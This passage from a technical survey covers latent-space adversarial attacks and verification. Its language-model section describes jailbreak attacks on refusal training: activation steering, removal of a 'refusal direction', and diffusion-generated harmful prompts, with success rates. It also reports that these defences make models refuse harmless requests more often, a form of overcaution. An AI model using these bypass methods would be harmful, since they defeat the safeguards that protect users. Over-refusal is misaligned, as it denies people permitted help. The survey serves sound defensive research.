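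Part of the gap comes from the attack budgets. Xiao and colleagues chose each latent budget by looking at the quality of the generated images, and they note that the resulting change in pixels can be large. The latent and pixel budgets have no common scale, so the success rates of the two attacks are not directly comparable. The latent attack also wasn't always stronger in their results. Against standard classifiers, the pixel attack reduced accuracy on digits to 3.92%, compared with 10.74% for the latent attack, and both attacks reduced accuracy on ImageNet almost to zero.

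The amount of training data also matters. If latent errors are ordinary generalization errors, a classifier that generalizes worse should be easier to attack in latent space. The Squiggles classifier was trained on 66 million pictures and misclassified 1.25% of new ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the standard classifier in this experiment misclassified 8.2% of the test images before any attack.

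A latent attack through a VAE also encodes and decodes the image, and this VAE blurs it. The results don't include accuracy on unperturbed reconstructions, so some of the apparent successes may be images that the classifier would have misclassified anyway. The flow used by Yüksel and colleagues reconstructs images exactly, and their latent attack left a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with 58.8% accuracy. The two attacks had different budgets and numbers of steps, but the difference in accuracy is large enough to suggest that the VAE may be partly responsible.

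The most serious doubt is whether the labels are correct. Xiao and colleagues give the conditional generator a class, such as "cat", and label the resulting image with that class without having people check it. Maryam and colleagues had people check the results of a different latent search on CIFAR-10, also with a VAE. The search had fooled the classifier almost every time, but the confirmed success rate was 10%.

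A conditional generator can also make the classifier's task too easy. On handwritten digits, latent-trained classifiers got 98.63% of ordinary test images right but 99.66% of those altered by a single-step latent attack. An attack should not raise accuracy, and it probably did here because the generator, which receives the true label, redraws an untidy digit as a clear example of its class. Some of the resistance that latent training seemed to produce on digits may therefore come from the generator using the label to make images easier to classify.

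Some of these problems make latent attacks look stronger than they are and others make them look weaker, so a simple adjustment can't correct the CIFAR-10 figures. The figures show that classifiers fail on many outputs of this VAE, but it remains unknown how many of those outputs are on-manifold adversarial examples with the true label intact.

### Detecting generated images

The label is never in doubt when a classifier is trained to distinguish real photographs from AI-generated images. Any image a generator produces counts as generated, however distorted it is, so the generator's range is exactly the set of images the classifier should detect.

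Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, used latent perturbations to train detectors of AI-generated images. These detectors often do well on the generator they were trained on and badly on others. Zhou and colleagues suspected that this happens partly because detectors rely on patterns linked to the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. They kept the prompt and the model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, fixed and adjusted only this initial noise until the detector classified the image as a real photograph. The search succeeded for all 1,000 prompts, often within about ten steps. The images still matched their prompts as well as before, as measured by CLIP similarity, and the visible differences were mostly small changes in pose, lighting or background.

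They then added 6,000 of these pictures to the training data, labelled as generated. Their main detector is a linear classifier on CLIP's image features. For the best version, they also fine-tuned CLIP with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. The table gives accuracy on GenImage, a collection of real photographs and images from eight generators.

| Detector | Before | After | Training generator, before | Training generator, after |
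|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, only the linear classifier retrained | 79.2% | 84.1% | 95.9% | 95.3% |
| CLIP with LoRA | 79.2% | 94.6% | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 70.2% | 74.1% | 99.3% | 84.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement was on images from generators that were not used in training. With LoRA, accuracy on images from BigGAN, which works quite differently from a diffusion model, rose from 57.5% to 97.3%. The ResNet-50 also improved on images from new generators, but its accuracy fell by 15 points on images from the generator used in training.

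The LoRA detector's rise from 79.2% to 94.6% combines the effects of LoRA and the new pictures, because the 79.2% comes from the version with an unmodified CLIP. Zhou and colleagues also trained the same LoRA detector on pixel attacks of three types and three strengths, and the best result was 83.5%. LoRA alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, unless the pixel perturbations offset its benefit. They argue that pixel noise hides the traces a generator leaves, while a latent perturbation preserves them because the picture still passes through the whole generator. Training a detector on 6,000 additional pictures generated from ordinary random noise would show how much the adversarial search contributed.

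The retrained detectors were also harder to fool with latent attacks. A new latent search fooled the original CLIP detector for 75% of prompts, the one with a retrained linear classifier for 57%, and the LoRA version for 25%. As in the work on ordinary classifiers, resistance to latent attacks and accuracy on new data improved together.

The LoRA detector caught an average of 96.8% of images from more recent generators, including Flux and Stable Diffusion 3. That test set contains only generated images, so the score doesn't measure how often the detector wrongly flags real photographs. On Chameleon, a collection of images found online, the detector recognised 90.2% of the real photographs but only 33.9% of the generated images.

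## Latent adversarial training in language models

The image methods all decode a perturbed latent code into a picture before passing it to the classifier. Latent adversarial training of language models skips this step. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Its layers update these vectors in sequence, and the last layer gives probabilities for the next token. The attacker changes the updated vectors, called activations, partway through, and the remaining layers run on the changed versions. Nothing turns the changed activations back into text, so they may not correspond to any possible prompt.

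Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, regard this as an advantage because the search can trigger failures for which nobody has found a prompt. They hope that a model trained to behave well when its activations are changed will also behave well on prompts its developers did not foresee. They are not trying to stop someone who can edit the activations.

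### Whether a prompt could produce the same activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations and gives an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from unmodified activations.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt produces the activations of a steered model. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations at every token to change the model's behaviour. The possible prompts are countable, so their activations are scattered points in a continuous space, and a shifted point almost never lands on another one. In tests on three small models, the prompt-recovery algorithm failed at the first token for every steered prompt, though the nearest real tokens usually spelled out the original prompt.

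The theorem does not cover the perturbations used in training, which differ from token to token, but by the same counting argument, they probably rarely match a prompt either. An exact match is a very strict test, since even a harmless rounding error would fail it. How close the perturbed activations are to natural ones matters more, but Mishra and colleagues leave this question to future work. Casper and colleagues take a rough precaution by clipping each perturbed activation to the range seen in the current batch, though the clipped values may still form an unusual combination.

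*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a separately trained network that can generate text from an activation. Using that text as a prompt may not reproduce the activation.

### The training objective

The targeted form of the method comes from Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a harmless answer y, such as a refusal, and a harmful answer ỹ. Let f now stand for the layers before the perturbation and g for those after it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) writes the objective in one line:

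min_θ max_δ [ loss(g(f(x) + δ), y) − loss(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ], with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

The search for δ makes the refusal less likely and the harmful answer more likely. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reverse both effects. The untargeted form, which Casper and colleagues used, keeps only the first term, so the search makes the right answer less likely without specifying a replacement. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two forms, the untargeted one was about as good or slightly worse against most of the six attacks and much worse against two.

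Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. They do this only at the prompt's tokens, because the attacker and the model train on different answers. They chose four layers spread through the network, such as layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of a 32-layer model, each with its own limit on the perturbation δ. Another loss term, computed on ordinary conversations without perturbations, keeps the model useful.

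The most effective of the six attacks succeeded against the original Llama-3-8B 48.8% of the time. Ordinary refusal training reduced the highest success rate to 14.3%, and adding perturbations to the embeddings and hidden layers reduced it to 6.8%. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

Latent adversarial training does not protect against all changes in activations. Mishra and colleagues tested a Llama-3-8B model trained with this method. A simple prompt attack succeeded 92.8% of the time on the ordinary model and never on the adversarially trained one, but steering still succeeded 91.0% of the time, compared with 99.0% on the ordinary model. This may be because steering also changes the activations of the answer, which Sheshadri and colleagues do not perturb during training.

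#### The size and shape of the perturbation

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of an activation perturbation is hard to interpret or choose in a principled way. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* limits this size to 6.0 and uses 16 search steps, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a limit of 2.0 and 8 steps on other models. These limits are not comparable because activation scales differ between models and layers.

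Sheshadri and colleagues also call a spherical limit "unnatural", since activations vary more in some directions than in others. In an experiment on removing a model's knowledge of Harry Potter, they rescaled the perturbations to allow larger ones in the directions of greater variation, much as a generator's Jacobian rescales steps in a latent code. The rescaled version removed less of the knowledge but did less harm to general ability. They also changed how they updated the model's weights, so the rescaling may not explain the whole difference.

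#### Whether the training answer is still right

An image classifier trained on a perturbed picture learns the wrong label if the perturbation has changed the true one. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that perturbations in safety training do not have to preserve the prompt's meaning, because the model should not produce harmful text for any prompt.

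Some of the problem may remain, though. An untargeted search could make a refusal less likely by making the request look harmless to the model, and training would then teach the model to refuse harmless requests. This should happen less with a targeted search, because it also has to make the harmful answer more likely.

### Evidence that activations are more abstract than tokens

Casper et al. and Sheshadri et al. both justify the method by saying that hidden activations represent concepts more abstractly than the input does. A small change to the activations could then have the same effect as extensively rewording the input.

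Studies of ordinary text support the premise. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's activations for translations of the same sentences into 53 languages and found that they were most alike at layer 57 of 81. Similarity was much lower for sentences in ciphers, which suggests that it depends on the model understanding the text. *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks* (2025) found that, during training, information about a text's language becomes concentrated in the lower layers, while deeper layers develop representations of meaning that hold across languages. Several middle layers carry some of both. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng et al., 2026) also reports that models construct higher-order linguistic features in the middle layers.

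These studies measured activations produced by real sentences, so they do not show that a perturbation found by gradient search changes meaning. Similarly, diffusion models usually turn latent codes into recognisable objects, but Liu and colleagues found codes that produced unintelligible images.

The best layers for training do not fit the rationale well either. Casper and colleagues got their best results at layer 4 of 32 for text generation and used layer 3 of 24 for text classification, well before the layers where translations have the most similar representations. A perturbation at an early layer can still affect abstract features because it passes through the later layers, but so can a perturbation of the embeddings.

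Direct comparisons of hidden-layer and embedding perturbations in adversarial training have given conflicting results. Casper and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing a hidden layer, with one clear exception, but they chose the layer by trying several. Hu and colleagues found the reverse on Llama-3-8B, where at least one of five attacks succeeded on 94% of harmful requests after hidden-layer training and on 88% after embedding training. They had tuned their settings on the embedding method, which may have favoured it.

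The benefit also has an explanation that does not depend on abstraction. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, analysed a simplified transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. They prove an upper bound on its error under attack that falls as training allows larger perturbations to the embeddings. This is plausible because an input change of a given length moves the embedding by at most that length times the embedding matrix's largest singular value, so a large enough range of training perturbations includes it. However, their inputs are continuous vectors rather than words, so the result does not cover the step from perturbed vectors to real text.

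Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that the method removes the internal circuitry behind harmful behaviour. They write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" this.

### How the training changes refusal

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-2-7B-chat with two further-trained versions, one trained with embedding perturbations and the other with untargeted perturbations at layer 4. They gave each model 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, computed the difference in activations for each pair, and used a singular value decomposition to see how many directions these differences occupied.

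| | Original | Embedding-trained | Latent-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance along the main direction | 49% | 44% | 54% |
| Variance along the next direction | 5% | 5% | 20% |

Abbas and colleagues found that latent training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, though they had expected it to spread refusal over many. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance, compared with 54% in the original model.

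They then averaged the differences to get a single "refusal direction" for each model, removed it from the activations, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

| Direction removed | Original | Embedding-trained | Latent-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |
| The original model's | 20.4% | 24.0% | 25.8% |
| The latent-trained model's | 10.8% | 13.7% | 16.9% |

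Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent training makes a model more vulnerable to the removal of its own refusal direction. The comparison with the embedding-trained model supports this, but the gap between the latent-trained model's 16.9% and the original model's 20.4% is within the margin of error. In the table, the direction from the latent-trained model also did the most damage to every model, and the latent-trained model withstood it best. Its low score therefore seems to come from a more accurate direction rather than from weaker refusal.

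A direction that works across models is unlikely to be a quirk of one network, which is some evidence that the training acts on a shared representation of refusal. But Abbas and colleagues are uncertain what the directions mean, and they tested only one small model and did not use the targeted form of training.

### Perturbations that act like paraphrases

In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) used activation perturbations for a different problem: a model's answers can get much worse when a user rewords a question. They gave Llama-2-13b-chat 100 questions with ten paraphrases each. The paraphrase with the worst answer tended to be further from the original question in the model's hidden layers, and greater distance correlated modestly (0.36) with a larger drop in quality.

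Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, therefore looks for a distant perturbation that preserves the meaning. The usual attack limits the size of the perturbation and maximises the loss. Fu and Barez limit the change in loss and maximise the size:

maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε,

where J(δ) is the loss on the correct answer with the perturbation in place. They impose the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight on violations of the constraint. The search alternates between updating δ to reduce −‖δ‖ + λ(|J(δ) − J(0)| − ε) and updating λ, which rises when the loss has grown too much and falls otherwise. The model then trains to give the correct answer with δ in place.

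The reasoning is that a true paraphrase rarely raises the loss by much. However, a change that barely raises the loss is not necessarily a paraphrase. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is the Louvre in?" have the same answer but are not paraphrases, and a perturbation in a direction the model ignores would also leave the loss unchanged. The perturbations grew steadily however tight the limit was, which would make sense if the search had found such directions, but nobody translated the perturbations back into text to check.

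The table shows how often a judge model chose each trained model's answer over GPT-4's. The worst case uses only the least successful wording of each question.

| | Llama-3-8B, worst | Llama-3-8B, average | Mistral-7B, worst | Mistral-7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44% | 15.39% | 0.01% | 12.62% |
| Untargeted latent training | 2.04% | 14.98% | 1.38% | 12.06% |
| Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing | 1.99% | 15.48% | 1.59% | 14.05% |

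The worst-case gains over ordinary fine-tuning range from about half a point to four points. The largest was on a 13-billion-parameter model that Fu and Barez tested on only 40 questions. Untargeted latent training did about as well in the worst case on both models in the table, so the constraint mainly helped the average. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B, removing the constraint lowered the worst-case rate from 4.98% to 1.56%. But the full method scored 1.99% on the same model in the main comparison, so differences of this size may come from the settings or from chance.

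### Realistic prompts and continuous perturbations

Hu and colleagues start from failures that activation perturbations do not seem to fix. A model can resist an optimised attack and still comply when someone translates the same request or puts it in the past tense. These reworded prompts are ordinary language and tend to work on many models, whereas optimised attacks exploit the weaknesses of one. The difference resembles that between on-manifold and off-manifold errors in images.

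To find the natural failures, they use a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage instead of only writing from left to right. They give it a harmful answer and have it fill in prompts that could have led to that answer. From 1,000 candidates for each harmful behaviour, they keep the 16 that work best on the model under training. They then perturb the embeddings of these prompts and train the model to refuse. They limit the number of steps in the perturbation search, but not how far the embeddings can move.

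The generator thus supplies real text, and the perturbations cover the space around it. Tests on Llama-3-8B separate their contributions. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Training | Optimised text | Many random variations | Prompts from a diffusion model | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding perturbations only | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
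| Hidden-layer perturbations only | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Diffusion-generated prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts and embedding perturbations | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Training on embedding perturbations alone stopped random variations but not natural prompts, and training on generated prompts alone did the reverse. Each method left 88% of the requests open to some attack. Training on both kept most of both benefits, much as joint training on latent and pixel perturbations did for image classifiers.

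The content of the generated text also matters. When Hu and colleagues trained the model on the 16 least effective candidates for each behaviour, it resisted 39% of diffusion-generated attacks. It resisted 78% when trained on the 16 most effective, and 46% when trained on just one effective prompt per behaviour.

The test favours the method in one respect, because the training prompts and the strongest attack come from the same diffusion technique. On prompts written by another language model, the attack success rate was 13% after either kind of training alone and 8% after both, a much smaller gain. The main results do not include translated or past-tense requests, the examples that motivated the work.

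All these defences also made the model refuse harmless requests more often. On a test of questions that only sound dangerous, the original model complied 66% of the time. Compliance fell to 54% with generated prompts alone, 46% with embedding perturbations (with or without generated prompts), and 44% with hidden-layer perturbations.

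## Verifying a classifier over a generator's outputs

When a latent attack fails, a stronger search might still succeed. A verifier tries to rule this out by proving that no error exists in a stated set of codes. If Z is that set, such as all the codes on a line between two faces, the claim to prove is

f(G(z)) = y for every z in Z.

The verifier treats the generator and classifier as one network whose input is the code. Z contains infinitely many codes, so the verifier passes the whole set through the layers at once and checks that the classifier predicts y for every possible output. A sound verifier never certifies a false claim, and a complete one also proves every true claim. Most fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes fail to certify a robust classifier. These proofs are deterministic, unlike the statistical certificates that *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) obtains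 by smoothing in latent space.

The proof covers every output the generator produces from Z, whether the changes are semantic or noise-like. It therefore holds whichever view of latent perturbations is right, but its practical value depends on how well those outputs match the images the classifier will be given.

### A line segment, layer by layer

Suppose an invented generator produces images of two pixels, with brightnesses a and b. Its last step is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The set Z is the line between two codes, and t is the position along it, from 0 to 1. Before the ReLU, the line runs from (−1, 2) to (3, 0). The first number crosses zero at t = 0.25, so the verifier splits the line there. Two classifiers detect an attribute when their score is positive:

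| t | Before ReLU | Image (a, b) | Score 2a + b − 1 | Score 2a + b − 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 2) | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | (0, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 1 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 5 | 4.2 |

Each score is linear between neighbouring rows, so it cannot fall below the lower of its two end values. The first classifier's score is positive in all three rows, which proves that it detects the attribute everywhere on the line.

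Interval bound propagation takes less computation but gives looser bounds. It keeps only the range of each number, here 0 to 3 for a and 0 to 2 for b. The resulting box contains the image (0, 0), which scores −1, so the proof fails even though the generator never produces that image from this line.

The second classifier's score is negative between t = 0.1 and t = 0.3, so it detects the attribute on exactly 80% of the line.

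### Bounds on a fraction of the line

In a large generator, each layer can split the line again, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) controls this growth with a verifier called ApproxLine, which replaces runs of short neighbouring pieces with boxes and keeps the other pieces exact. If it boxed the first quarter of the line in the example, the second classifier's score there could be anything from −0.3 to 0.2, so that quarter could contribute anywhere from 0% to its full 25%. The exact piece contributes 70%, so the guaranteed bounds are 70% and 95%, and the true value is 80%.

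Many verifiers use convex sets instead, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. A convex set that contains a face looking left and the same face looking right must also contain their pixel average, a double exposure that the generator would not produce. On handwritten digits, two precise convex methods failed to prove anything.

Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on 64-by-64-pixel CelebA faces. The decoder had 74,128 neurons, and the detector, which covered 40 attributes, had 24,676. For 100 pairs of photographs, each showing the same celebrity with the same attribute labels, they bounded the average fraction of the line on which the detector's answers stayed the same. The gap between the upper and lower bounds averaged less than 0.002, and the calculation took under 30 seconds. The exact method often ran out of memory, and random sampling often reached the 60-second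 limit before its estimate was as precise.

They also drew a line between the latent codes of a face and its mirror image, along which the head appears to turn. The classifier's output provably stayed the same along the whole line for at least 32 of the 40 attributes. When they added a moustache to one face, the output stayed the same for 30 attributes, including "bald" and "young". The output for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line.

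These bounds are very tight, but they measure only whether the detector's answer stays constant. A person might hesitate to call a face with a heavy moustache beardless, so some of the changed answers could be correct. Mirman and colleagues note that the method can check a generator against a trusted detector, a detector against a trusted generator, or the consistency of two networks when neither is trusted.

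### Choosing a direction instead of two endpoints

A straight line between two images' latent codes may not follow the intended change. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, note that the line between two views of a face may also change the person's gender, and that the line from a digit to the same digit rotated by 30° may pass through a rotation of 90°. For some changes, such as a particular dog lying down, there may be no second photograph to supply the line's other endpoint.

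The GCERT framework starts from one image and moves its latent code along a line segment in a single direction. It requires independence, meaning that only the intended feature changes, because otherwise a failed proof would not show which feature caused the failure. It also requires continuity, meaning that this feature changes steadily, so that the segment contains every intermediate image and no others. Without continuity, the length of the segment would not control the size of the change.

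GCERT finds the directions by splitting JᵀJ, the pullback metric, into a low-rank matrix and a noise matrix, then taking perpendicular singular vectors of the low-rank matrix. To change only the eyes, it computes directions for the eye region and projects them onto directions that leave the rest of the image unchanged. GCERT found about 35 directions for 256 by 256 pixel face images, but only two to four for CIFAR-10 images.

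For continuity, Yuan and colleagues briefly retrain the generator with an extra penalty. They pick two random codes, z₀ and z₁, and a third code, z_λ, a fraction λ of the way between them. With the sign that their explanation requires, the penalty is

‖G(z_λ) − λG(z₁) − (1 − λ)G(z₀)‖.

This discourages sudden jumps, but the image that minimises it is a pixel average of the two end images, which looks like a double exposure. Such averages also cause problems for convex methods. The generator's original training loss therefore has to keep the intermediate images realistic.

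Yuan and colleagues define continuity as a limit on how much the generator stretches or shrinks distances. This limit does not ensure that the segment contains exactly the intended images, although they argue that it does. A generator can satisfy the limit and still be unable to produce some real rotations of a digit, or it can gradually begin changing another feature. In 10,000 checks of rotation, shift, scale and shear, the size of the change always stayed within the expected range, but no comparable ground truth exists for changes such as opening the eyes.

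#### Passing the segment to a verifier

GCERT can pass the segment of codes to an existing verifier, which treats the generator as extra layers of the classifier. If the generator is piecewise linear, GCERT can instead compute the exact chain of image segments and pass that to the classifier. Image generators usually end in a sigmoid or tanh, which keeps pixel values within range but isn't piecewise linear, so Yuan and colleagues replace it with two ReLUs that clip the values.

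Using a segment greatly reduces the cost. For a network with L layers of up to N neurons, they give the cost of complete verification as (2ᴺ)ᴸ for an ordinary region and (N²)ᴸ for a segment, which is polynomial in N when the depth is fixed. They combined GCERT with three existing verifiers:

| Task | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four digit classifiers | Rotation | Average certified limit from 41.1° to 90.0°, in 1 to 4 seconds per image |
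| Matching two photographs of a face | Turning the head | Same answer on 97.6% to 100% of the segment |
| Matching two photographs of a face | Opening or closing the eyes, or adding glasses | Same answer on 60.3% to 69.7% |
| Steering a car | Light fog | Certified for 96.2% of images |
| Steering a car | Heavy fog | Certified for 61.7% of images |

The verifier for the steering task is incomplete, so the network may be robust on some of the uncertified images. Results at the largest rotation limit also need careful interpretation, because a "1" rotated by 90° looks like a dash, and it is unclear whether a classifier should still call it a 1.

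Yuan and colleagues measured precision by the average gap between the lowest and highest value of each pixel. For rotations of up to 30° either way, the gap was 0.075 for GCERT and 0.120 for DeepG, a verifier that works from the formula for rotation. DeepG's bounds cover every image the formula gives, while GCERT's cover only the rotations its generator produces. GCERT's smaller gap could therefore come partly from leaving out real rotations, which the comparison did not check.

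### Leaving the generator out of the proof

An image contains far more numbers than a latent code, so bounds tend to become loose as they pass through a generator. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents AuditAI, a framework that avoids passing bounds through the generator. It takes directions such as pose, smile or cloud cover from trained GANs, then trains a classifier that shares the GAN's latent space. The verifier therefore needs to bound only the layers between the latent code and the classifier's output.

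Each unit test checks whether the classifier's answer stays correct when one latent feature varies by up to ε. The verified error is the share of test images for which this was not proved. For a classifier that detects glasses, the verified error under changes of pose was 1% at ε = 0.5, 20% at ε = 1 and 48% at ε = 2. On 100 ImageNet classes, where the latent codes have a different scale, it rose from 20% at ε = 0.005 to 89% at ε = 0.02.

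AuditAI also checks how far the generator can be trusted. Workers trying to tell real chest X-rays from generated ones did little better than chance up to ε = 1, but they picked the real image more than 70% of the time at ε = 4 and above. Bharadhwaj and colleagues recommend leaving such large ranges out of the published specification. Labels became less reliable even below ε = 4. An existing pneumonia classifier's accuracy on generated images fell from 85% at ε = 0.5 to 75% at ε = 2.

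Another test shows how latent changes differ from real ones. Bharadhwaj and colleagues took 1,000 certified images of towers and changed the brightness directly in the pixels. Their method flagged 96 images as vulnerable to attack when ε was 0.5 and 85 when it was 1.5. They regard this as a sign of robustness, but no images would have been vulnerable if the proof had covered the pixel changes. The counts may be too high because the method can also flag safe images.

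At deployment, AuditAI encodes a new image and checks whether the relevant feature lies in a range averaged over the training images. This check is a useful warning, but it does not extend the proof to the new image, because that image differs from the training images in many other features.

#### An encoder that can run backwards

Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, also remove the decoder from the proof. LVM stands for latent variable model, which covers models such as VAEs and GANs. They split the classifier in two and attach an invertible encoder to the features at the split. The verifier runs the encoder backwards from a set of codes to a set of features, then passes these through the rest of the classifier. They use a separate decoder only to train the latent space and display counterexamples.

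They tested a classifier that labels faces as male or female, using 100 lines between a face and its mirror image:

| Method | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet-18 decoder | 0 | 42 | 58 | none |
| Invertible encoder, 32 dimensions | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |

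The ResNet-18 decoder produced the best images of the four models, with an FID of 89.6 compared with 218.6 for the small decoder, but it allowed no proofs. A decoder that produces better images can therefore make verification harder.

The invertible encoder also ensures that two real images with the same code have the same features at the cut, so the classifier must give them the same answer. The proof therefore applies to any real image whose code lies exactly on the line. But because a line has no thickness, the code of a real image of a half-turned head will usually lie beside it. When Hanspal and Lomuscio used small regions that extend in every latent direction, they could verify fewer than 10% of them, and only up to a size of 0.01.

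Counterexamples also become harder to interpret. Only 34% of the counterexamples found for faces still fooled the full classifier after decoding. A short gradient search from each of the others found a valid counterexample nearby.

### Learned specifications for weather and other shifts

For fog or snow, nobody has a simple formula for the set of images a classifier should handle. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, learn this set from pairs of clean and altered images. A conditional VAE takes an image x and a code z and produces altered versions of x:

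S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }.

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are learned functions that set the typical alteration and its spread, and δ limits the size of the alteration. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier labels every image in S(x) correctly.

Their generators end in a sigmoid for every pixel value, so the exact splitting method can't be used. The verifier first encloses each sigmoid between two straight lines. If it finds a counterexample, it checks whether the pixel values match the real sigmoids. If they don't, it rules out the false counterexample by adding a bound made of two straight pieces that touches the curve at that point, then tries again. This tightens the bounds only where the proof needs it. For one pair of digit networks, the average certified δ rose from 0.139 to 0.157, and the average time rose from 8 to 84 seconds.

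The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images Wu and colleagues could certify within 20 minutes each:

| Shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

The same δ can mean a different amount of change for each generator and image, so the rows can't be used to rank the shifts by difficulty. The comparison between training methods is more informative because it uses one generator. At δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues certified 86.6% of sheared digits for a classifier trained to handle such shifts, 73.8% for one trained on pixel attacks, and 62.4% for an ordinary one.

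#### Later uses

Problems of this kind have since become standard tests for verification tools. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes the sheared digits. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the fastest tools solved most problems in a conditional GAN benchmark in about ten seconds or less.

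Other researchers verify systems that steer using camera images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) joins a generator of runway views to the network that steers a taxiing aircraft and proves that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting positions. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) divides a latent space into convex regions and verifies a driving network over each one, including under changes in brightness and motion blur.

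*Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) uses a generator to model the attacker instead of the scene. Its verifier computes bounds that contain all the noise the generator can produce, then looks for noise within them that breaks a communication system. Because the bounds also contain noise the generator cannot produce, the verifier checks each counterexample by searching for a generator input that causes the same failure.

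### What remains outside the proof

A certificate over a generator's outputs says nothing directly about a real image that the generator cannot reproduce. Suppose the closest certified output to a real image is a distance β away. To cover the real image as well, the verifier would have to prove that

f(G(z) + r) = y for every z in Z and every r with ‖r‖ ≤ β.

This adds a pixel ball around every output. With the CIFAR-10 autoencoder Shamir and colleagues used, β would average about 26 times the distance a pixel attack needed, so an ordinary classifier could not satisfy the condition. The gap affects statistical certificates in latent space just as much.

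Missing variation is harder to notice. If a generator trained on faces never learned to draw glasses properly, a verifier might prove that glasses have no effect on the classifier. Hanspal and Lomuscio warn of this problem in methods that use a decoder. The segments in GCERT also leave out almost all combinations of changes, so separate proofs for smiling and for turning the head do not cover a face that does both at once.

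A verifier can certify wrong answers if the true label changes within the set of latent codes it checks. For example, if a "4" becomes a "9" partway along a segment, a proof that the classifier outputs "4" everywhere on the segment also proves that it misclassifies the rest of the segment. The verifier cannot detect this because it takes the true label y as given.

Defenders of learned specifications accept most of these limits. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same point and calls for human review of both the learned shifts and the counterexamples. They reply that a stated set of outputs can still be tested and improved. If a proof fails, engineers can look at the counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A successful proof shows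 that the classifier is reliable on a large class of inputs.

The alternatives to using a generator are also limited. A pixel ball of radius 0.1 is no less arbitrary, and it excludes most changes in pose or weather. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method describes all the images a vehicle might encounter, so without a generator, verification may cover only small pixel changes.

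This is a good argument for using learned specifications, but inspecting counterexamples helps only when a proof fails. If the generator leaves out difficult cases, the proof is more likely to succeed, and then there are no counterexamples to inspect. The remedy is to test the generator separately on held-out real images. The aircraft study uses a recall metric to compare generators, and Hanspal and Lomuscio measure how far the codes of real intermediate poses lie from the certified line. Checking whether a pixel ball covers a new image only requires subtracting the original from it, but with a decoder the check requires searching for the nearest certified output, and the certificate applies only if that output matches the new image exactly.

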